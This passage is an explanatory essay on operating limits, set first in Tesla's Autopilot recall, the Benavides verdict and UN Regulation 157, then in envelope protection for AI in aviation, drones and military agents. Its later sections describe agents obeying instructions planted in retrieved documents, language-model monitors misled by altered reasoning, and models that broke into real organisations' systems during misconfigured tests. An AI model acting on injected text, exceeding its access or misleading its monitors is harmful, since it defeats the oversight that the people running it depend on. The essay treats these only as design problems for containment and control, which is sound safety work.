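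This time the board named Tesla's failure to restrict where drivers could use Autopilot as a contributing factor. It also named NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check such restrictions.

### Tesla's reply

During the investigation of another fatal crash, in Mountain View, California, in 2018, Tesla told the NTSB that limits on the operational design domain do not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". The company added that an attentive driver could use Autopilot safely on both divided and undivided roads.

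SAE's taxonomy does not support the first claim, because it gives Level 2 features a limited domain. However, it does not require that domain to be enforced, so it left Tesla free to let drivers decide where to use the feature. Ordinary cruise control also works on any road, and few people expect carmakers to block it in towns.

The comparison with cruise control is weaker than it looks because a driver using cruise control still has to steer, which is hard to do without watching the road. Autopilot steers, leaving the driver to supervise. The NTSB cites several studies that found people are poor at monitoring automation, and evidence that drivers do not fully understand what these systems can do. Relying on Tesla's second claim is safe only if drivers stay attentive, and the Williston data show how long one driver could go without touching the wheel.

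### The December 2023 recall

NHTSA later changed its view of drivers who misused Autopilot. In a new investigation, it identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. Tesla then recalled all its models with Autopilot, an estimated 2,031,220 vehicles, on 12 December 2023. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the company conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

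NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five problems and Tesla's remedy for each:

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Drivers may not realise that Autosteer has switched off | An optional setting in which overriding the steering also switches off the cruise control |
| Drivers can engage Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks when the car approaches traffic controls there |
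| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as they engage it | More monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension of Autopilot after three or five forced disengagements |
| Alerts are hard to notice | Larger text, placed higher on the screen in two models |

Only the second remedy concerns the type of road. Tesla kept its written limit on roads and, when drivers crossed it, monitored them more closely instead of making Autopilot unavailable. Suspending a driver's access to Autopilot is a little like suspending a pilot's certificate, except that drivers lose access for inattention, not for using Autopilot on an unsuitable road.

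Tesla distributed the remedy quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counts 2,007,492 remedied vehicles by the end of 2025, or about 99%, but this figure measures only installation. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, after 20 crashes of cars that already had the new software. In nine of them the car hit something in its path, in six it lost grip on a slippery road, and in five the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer.

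Twenty crashes among about two million cars do not show whether the remedy made Autopilot safer or had no effect. To determine that, NHTSA needed to know how far people had driven with the system on before and after the update, so it asked Tesla for those distances. NHTSA's own tests provided more direct evidence. When testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. They also found that a driver could turn off the optional setting while driving.

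Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible. His criticism fits the second remedy best, because Tesla's cars had been using road types to set speeds since at least 2016 and the company did not need new sensors to restrict Autopilot by road.

Tesla's manual also rules out driving in weather with poor visibility. A map cannot show these conditions, so the cameras have to detect them. NHTSA is investigating this problem in Full Self-Driving, a more extensive Tesla system that also needs a supervising driver. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that in March 2026 the agency moved the investigation to a more advanced stage and expanded it to about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA (2026) plans to study how well the updated software detects poor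 visibility and what warnings it gives the driver.

### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla has said that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrides the automatic speed control.

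In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School (2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives the compensatory damages against Tesla as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. If those two sums are 33% of the total, the jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which make up most of what Tesla owes.

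Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court. In August, a trade association of manufacturers supported Tesla, arguing that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still asking the court to set the verdict aside (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

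The manufacturers' argument has some merit, since no carmaker can prevent every reckless act and the jury put most of the blame on McGee. But whether Tesla should have offered Autopilot on a road with intersections is a separate question from whether the driver was at fault. The plaintiffs' argument also shows a weakness of any advisory limit, because owners weigh a warning in a manual against everything else they have heard about the product, including its name.

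### UN Regulation 157

A Level 3 system drives the car in the conditions it is designed for, and the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road until the system signals them to take over. UN Regulation 157, which came into force in January 2021, sets requirements for approving one type of Level 3 system, the automated lane keeping system. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation, and the United States is not one of them.

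The regulation, published by the UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, allows these systems to operate only on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier or similar separation between opposing traffic. The road's design must also prevent traffic from cutting across the car's path. Neither US-27A nor US 441 would have met this last condition.

The driver cannot activate the system unless several other conditions are met:

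- The driver is in the seat, with the belt fastened, and is available to take over.
- The system has passed its self-checks and has no fault that affects safe operation.
- The recorder that logs who was in control is working.
- The weather and the road are within the limits that the manufacturer has declared.

When one of these conditions is about to end, the system alerts the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds and then stops with its hazard lights on, a last resort that an airliner in flight does not have.

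GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* records that the original text covered highway speeds of up to 60 km/h, about half the speed of the Tesla at Williston. On a motorway, this limited the system to traffic jams. The low limit makes the car's task much easier because, at a deceleration of 4 m/s², the car needs about 35 metres to stop from 60 km/h but about 163 metres from 130 km/h. At the higher speed, its sensors must recognise an obstacle almost five times further away. Regulators later raised the maximum to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes, for manufacturers that can show the system is safe under those conditions.

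Mercedes-Benz obtained German approval for one such system, Drive Pilot, in December 2021. The car combines cameras, radar and a laser scanner with a detailed map. It also has microphones to pick up sirens and a moisture sensor in the wheel arch to detect a wet road. At first, Drive Pilot worked at up to 60 km/h on about 13,000 km of German motorway, nearly the whole network. It was unavailable in tunnels, roadworks and bad weather. Mercedes-Benz later obtained approval for 95 km/h, but only in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle.

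Each condition reduces the time the owner can use the system. In a hypothetical case, a driver spends 30% of motorway time below 60 km/h, the weather is suitable for 80% of that time, and 90% of the remainder is outside tunnels and roadworks. The system is then available for 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 22%, of the driver's time on motorways, and never on other roads. A buyer might therefore value Autopilot more, even though it does less of the driving.

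Responsibility may explain the difference between the two systems better than technology does. *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes an ALKS as performing the driving task instead of the driver. A manufacturer that promises this cannot rely on the driver to notice an unsuitable road. Tesla promised only to assist the driver, so it could treat any use outside the system's domain as the driver's mistake.

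### Training and supervision behind a written limit

An airliner's operating limitations are often advisory too. They still work better than the road limits in Tesla's manual, partly because they have legal force. An airline pilot must also qualify on each type of airliner, and the examiner asks about its limitations. US airline captains then take a proficiency check at least once a year. The airline needs a certificate to operate, and FAA inspectors supervise its training and procedures. In the cockpit, a second pilot can object when the first approaches a limit.

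The manual a Tesla owner received in 2016 had a ten-page section on driver assistance, with 16 warnings and four cautions. Nobody had to confirm that the owner had read them. Driving tests don't cover the limits of a particular car's software, and no employer or inspector reviews where a private owner uses it.

The NTSB concluded that the driver in the Williston crash either did not know of Tesla's guidance or did not heed it. Training could help in the first case and supervision in the second. Neither is necessary if Autopilot cannot be engaged on unsuitable roads, so enforced limits are most useful where a manufacturer sells directly to untrained people.

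Even in aviation, training often fails when pilots have to react within seconds, as in the rudder reversals and the A330 airspeed failures. Choosing a suitable road is more like balancing an A320neo before departure, because the driver can usually do it in advance. So drivers could have complied with Tesla's road limit fairly easily if someone had taught them what it meant and checked that they followed it.

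## Applying envelope protection to AI systems

Tesla could have enforced Autopilot's road limit because the car's map data already identified the type of road. With many other AI systems, it is harder to detect when a limit has been crossed. No simple instrument measures whether a camera image resembles the ones an image-recognition program was trained on, or whether a request to a chatbot falls within its intended use. Regulators and researchers have still begun to define operating envelopes for such systems, starting with AI in aircraft.

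### Learned components in aircraft

A learned component is software that engineers train on examples instead of writing every rule themselves. EASA's guidance sets one boundary for the whole system, called the operational domain, and another for the learned component inside it, called the operational design domain (ODD).

Suppose a manufacturer builds a camera system that finds the runway during an approach. Its operational domain might be daytime approaches in at least five kilometres of visibility. The learned component receives only pixels, so its operational design domain (ODD) has to describe contrast, glare, viewing angle and the size of the runway in the image. Someone then has to work out which images the camera can produce in five kilometres of visibility. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives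 only limited guidance on this step.

SAE's definition of an operational design domain (ODD) describes only what a system is designed for. In a 2026 discussion paper for aviation authorities, EASA also calls for evidence that the system works safely and reliably within its declared domain, including robustness tests, performance monitoring and control over configuration changes.

The main requirement at the edge of an AI system's operational design domain is to detect whether the system is still inside it. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) cites EASA's concept paper among the documents that call for monitors to do this. An Airbus hard limit also keeps the aircraft inside the boundary. If a monitor only detects the edge, something else must respond, often the crew, who may have to take over suddenly,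 as the pilots of Air France 447 did.

EASA has not yet made these ideas binding. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates EASA's proposal on trustworthy AI to 10 November 2025. EASA wrote it in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September. The proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. A second proposal will apply those standards to particular areas of aviation. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), from Aviación al Día, gave its expected date as 2026.

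In June 2026 EASA extended its concept paper to more advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. If nobody is there to take over, a warning at the edge of the domain is useless, and the manufacturer has to provide an automatic recovery.

EASA can also approve individual designs before general rules exist. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that the agency was working on special conditions for AI in large aircraft and that an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified in early 2026.

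The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace their decisions, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. A monitored domain does not meet that requirement by itself, because it limits where an opaque component may work but does not explain why the component failed inside that domain.

### Deriving the domain from data

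Experts usually write an ODD before development begins. Christensen and colleagues, from the German aerospace centre DLR, propose drawing it afterwards from recorded operating conditions. Each recorded state, such as a combination of altitude, speed and distance to another aircraft, becomes an anchor point. A new state receives a score from each anchor:

α_i = exp(−d_i² / 2)

Here d_i is the distance from the new state to anchor i, measured in units of that anchor's width. The score is 1 at the anchor itself, about 0.61 at one width and 0.14 at two. The method then combines the scores of all N anchors:

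α = 1 − (1 − α_1) · (1 − α_2) · … · (1 − α_N)

A state is inside the domain if α reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.986, five anchors each one width away are enough, because together they give an α of 0.991. Four give 0.976, so the state would be outside.

The researchers tested the method on simplified versions of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They used 622,110 recorded states for its vertical part and 385,925 for its horizontal part. They already knew the correct domain, so they could check the result against a million test points. Over 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the domain. But at the calibrated thresholds it accepted only 59% of the vertical points inside the domain and 46% of the horizontal ones, because large parts of the domain contained no recorded states.

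The DLR method works much better than drawing a boundary around all the data. Another test removed a region from the domain and measured how many points in that region each method wrongly accepted. The convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents that encloses the remaining data, accepted 55%. The DLR method accepted 4%, and about 0.5% once it had examples of forbidden points.

Because α falls gradually, engineers can also use it to warn operators before a system reaches the edge of its envelope. This may be a better use than a hard limit, because the researchers set their thresholds so that up to 10% of normal operating states would fall outside. A hard limit that interrupted normal work that often would be far worse than the nuisance activations that F-16 pilots disliked.

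A more serious problem, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method includes any conditions that are common in the recordings, even unsafe ones. Before 2009, A330s routinely cruised at 35,000 feet near tropical storms. A domain drawn from those flights could easily have included the conditions that blocked their pitot tubes. Christensen and colleagues therefore present the method as one piece of evidence within a wider safety case.

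### Cognition envelopes for search drones

Drones can also use language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, to decide what to do. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that finds a damaged blue bicycle while searching for a lost cyclist. The language model gave opposite answers when asked twice whether the find was relevant to a cyclist on a red bike.

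A geofence keeps a drone inside a permitted area, but it would not stop the drone from safely and legally searching the wrong forest. To catch such errors, *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal et al., 2026) proposes a "cognition envelope", an external check on whether a decision makes sense given the evidence. It works alongside the physical safety envelope.

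In their system, a language model describes an object that a drone has photographed, judges its relevance, and proposes areas to search. A separate program, which uses no language model, checks the proposal:

1. It estimates how long the missing person would need to walk to each area, allowing for slopes, rivers and the person's age and condition.
2. It estimates how strongly trails, shorelines and other features would attract that person.
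3. It multiplies the two estimates to score every area.
4. It compares the proposed area with the others, using both its rank and the ratio of its score to the highest score.
5. It approves the plan, refers it to a human operator or rejects it.

Rank alone could mislead, because an area that ranks third out of 50 may have only 2% of the top area's score and be a poor place to search. The program therefore approves a plan only if it passes on both rank and relative score. Otherwise, it refers the plan if it passes a lower threshold on either measure. Another check limits the time and battery power a plan may use.

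The researchers tested the system on ten search scenarios, half based on real cases. They varied the clue, the weather and the time since the person was last seen. The results below are from before the program updated its map to account for the clue.

| Location of the clue | Cases | Approved | Referred to a human | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the expected search area | 240 | 53% | 43% | 5% |
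| Far from where the person was last seen | 120 | 26% | 30% | 44% |

The check therefore responds to distance and walking time as its designers intended. The researchers did not score each plan against the missing person's actual location, so we cannot conclude from these figures that the rejected plans were mistaken. The researchers also have not yet tested the complete system on real drones.

A clue in an unexpected place can mean that either the plan or the map is wrong. If a child's mitten turns up across a river that the program had classed as impassable for her, she could die if a search there is rejected. To address this, the researchers let a clue raise the scores of nearby areas, which increased the approval rate for both groups.

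However, the program makes this update when the language model rates the clue as at least moderately relevant. If the model wrongly decides that a stranger's mitten belongs to the child, the same error produces a bad plan and makes the check more likely to approve it. The two frozen vanes on Lufthansa 1829 caused a similar problem because their readings matched. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues acknowledge that a check may rely on the same evidence as the model it checks, and suggest monitoring the quality of that evidence.

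In these tests the language model judged relevance correctly 57 times out of 60. It missed one clue because a bird blocked the view, and another because it did not understand what campfire smoke meant. The researchers concluded that the external check was most useful later, when the model chose where to search.

The check takes between three seconds and a minute, depending on the size of the search region. That would be far too slow to prevent a stall, but a search drone can continue its current task while it waits.

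### Operational domains for general AI

The search program works because it has a narrow task and a map. A general-purpose language model, by contrast, may write a poem for one user and summarise a medical record for the next. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that assessing the safety of such a model for every possible use is intractable. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle.

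Khlaaf proposes giving general AI systems an ODD too. It would describe:

- the field in which people use the system, such as law or health
- the people involved, including those whose data it uses and any human who supervises it
- the route by which harm could arise, such as training data or a user interface
- characteristics such as age or disability that may expose some groups to more harm
- the assets at risk, such as data or computing equipment

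The developer or user would then assess the risks of each intended application separately before deciding whether to deploy the system. This sensible approach resembles the flight manual's list of permitted kinds of operation, and would stop a company from using a good result in one field as evidence for another.

Khlaaf designed the categories for assessing risk, and they are less useful as a boundary that software could enforce. Most of them are not quantities that a monitor could read during use. For example, a conversation about a school essay can become one about the writer's depression without any clear signal that the field has changed from education to health. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the probability of each harm, and aircraft certification depends on such estimates.

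### Military command as a harder case

The difficulty increases when an AI system acts on its own. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as databases or email, over many steps to pursue a goal. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched a programme in which agents will search intelligence systems and present options to commanders.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) considers whether an operational design domain (ODD) could help define such an agent's task, and finds this harder than for driving. A carmaker can list weather, road types and speeds in advance, but a military operation changes constantly, and an enemy is trying to make the system fail.

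In one example, an agent proposes reassigning two military units. Moving the first, a maintenance unit, would change support areas. Moving the second, which protects the main force, would leave that force exposed an hour before it attacks. Both actions are reassignments, so a tester who groups actions by type might test only the harmless one and miss the danger, which depends on the unit's role and the timing.

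Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 mainly American, British and NATO documents. They concluded that testers can still support narrow claims about an agent in a defined role, but not broad claims about its behaviour. They ran no experiments of their own and inferred this mostly from how agents and test methods work. Secret military programmes may have better methods. The comparison with driving is still persuasive, because even a more capable agent would face an opponent who deliberately changes the conditions.

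### What made aircraft protection possible

Airbus could build hard limits because several conditions were all met. The table rates three kinds of system on these conditions. The ratings are judgements, and individual designs will differ.

| Condition in aircraft | Small drone in flight | Learned perception component | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few measurable variables**, such as speed and angle of attack | Holds: position, height, speed and battery charge | Weak: thousands or millions of pixels, with no direct measure of an unfamiliar scene | Holds for some actions, such as the size of a payment; fails for meaning |
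| **Known dynamics**, so engineers can predict the response to a command | Mostly holds, though gusts affect a light drone more | Weak: a small change in the image can change the output | Fails: the same request can lead to different series of actions |
| **A known recovery**, such as lowering the nose | Usually holds: hover, return or land | Holds only if another sensor or a person can take over | Partial: the agent can stop, but may not be able to undo what it has done |
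| **Independent sensors** to detect false readings | Partial: small drones carry few spares | Possible with radar, for example; a second camera sees the same fog | Weak for meaning: a second model may make the same mistake |
| **A stable configuration**, so that test results stay valid | Holds if the maker controls software changes | Holds if the maker freezes the trained component | Often fails: memory, tools and retrieved text can change behaviour |

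Drones are the closest match because they are also aircraft. A drone's flight software can enforce a geofence or a maximum height much as an Airbus limits its bank angle. A learned perception component can also be a fairly close match if the manufacturer freezes it and provides a different kind of sensor to check it.

Stopping is not always a reliable way for an agent to recover. An agent that halts halfway through moving a company's records may leave some in the old system and some in the new one. It also cannot take back an email it has sent. Engineers can make recovery more reliable by having the agent work on a copy, or by saving the original state before each change so that it can be restored.

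An agent's configuration can change without its developer releasing a new version. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea and passes its own earlier inferences to the next watch as if they were observations. Its memory affects its later behaviour, but the records still show the same certified software. When Airbus withdrew the L104 software, technicians could identify the affected computers by part number. An agent's accumulated memory has no part number, so its developer would have to record or reset it.

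An AI system may also receive text that an attacker has chosen to do the most damage. Ice crystals can block three pitot tubes, but aircraft designers did not have to assume that anyone was choosing the false readings. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent may treat a sentence in a retrieved document as an instruction. An attacker who can write to that document can therefore influence both the agent and any monitor that reads the same text.

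Using another language model as the monitor does not solve this. Richard and colleagues cite research in which language-model judges changed their verdicts when the scoring criteria were reworded but kept the same meaning. In another study, researchers altered an agent's written reasoning but not its actions, and the judge's rate of false positives rose by up to 90%. Such a judge may help people find cases to examine, but it is a poor substitute for a sensor such as an angle-of-attack vane.

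### Instructions and permissions

Developers often limit an agent through instructions, such as telling it to work only on a test database and not the live one. This is an advisory limit, however firmly they word it. If the agent has a password that opens both databases, only its own behaviour keeps it out of the live one.

Alternatively, the developer can give the agent an account that can access only the test database. Requests to any other database then fail, whatever the agent has concluded about its task. This is a hard limit as long as the account system works and the agent has no other way to reach those databases.

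The difference matters more as an agent does more work. Suppose an agent follows an instruction on 99.9% of the occasions when it could violate the instruction. If these occasions are independent, the probability of at least one violation in 1,000 occasions is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. In practice they are not independent, since a misunderstanding early in a task can affect every later step, but a small failure rate can still make a violation likely over many occasions.

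In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. This is one of the evaluation failures Richard and colleagues refer to.

Permissions are easier to enforce than limits on what a model's output means because they apply at a definite point, when the output becomes a command to a tool. A payment request contains an amount and a recipient, and a file request contains a location. Ordinary software can check these against a rule and block the request before the tool carries it out. As with runtime assurance, engineers have to verify only this small checker.

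Richard and colleagues describe several forms of this approach. Developers can write exact rules about which actions need approval. They can also verify a policy mathematically before deployment, so that the software later only has to check each action against it. Neither form can prove that an agent has understood its mission, because a goal written in ordinary language is less precise than a property that can be proved mathematically.

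Developers can sometimes replace a condition that depends on interpretation with one that software can measure. For example, software could require a commander's approval to move any unit with a protective role in the 12 hours before an attack, since no rule can reliably detect "a reassignment that endangers the attack". The unit's role and the timing are crude signs of danger, like the ice on a cockpit window that crews use to recognize severe icing they need to leave. The rule would delay some harmless moves and miss dangers that arise earlier.

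A limit on single actions can also miss a harmful sequence. An agent allowed to read customer records and send email could email those records to a stranger, even though each action is allowed on its own. The mechanical stops on the A300-600's rudder had the same weakness. A better rule would depend on earlier steps, for example by blocking outside email once the agent has opened the records.

### The cost of blocking legitimate work

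People use agents because agents can find solutions that nobody listed in advance, so each permission a developer removes may rule out a good solution. An agent without internet access cannot leak data to a website, but it also cannot look up the manual for an unfamiliar program. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues similarly note that faulty logic in their own envelope could block valid decisions or let unsafe ones through.

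When harmful actions are rare, a rule that blocks most of them can also block many more legitimate ones. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a rule blocks 90 of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. The rule blocks about 10,000 legitimate actions, or 111 for every harmful one it stops. If each interruption wastes a minute, preventing one harmful action takes nearly two hours. That delay is worthwhile if the action would have deleted a hospital's records, but not if it would only have misnamed a file.

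Constant interruptions can also make the agent less safe, because users may respond by giving it broader permissions, much as pilots might have switched off an Auto GCAS that intervened too often. This is a good reason to keep hard limits few and precise, and to reserve them for actions that are hard to reverse. For example, deleting the only copy of a file should have a stricter limit than editing a draft.

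For actions in between, the software can require a person's approval. The person can still allow an unusual but useful action. This gives the person, rather than the agent, the kind of override that Rogers wanted for pilots.

Referring plans to a person works only if the person has time to think about each one. In the drone experiment, the check referred 43% of plans to a human even when the clue was where searchers might expect it, so an operator with several drones could soon fall behind. Richard and colleagues warn that when people approve almost every recommendation, the system is in effect making the decisions. They suggest recording how often operators refuse a recommendation, and why.
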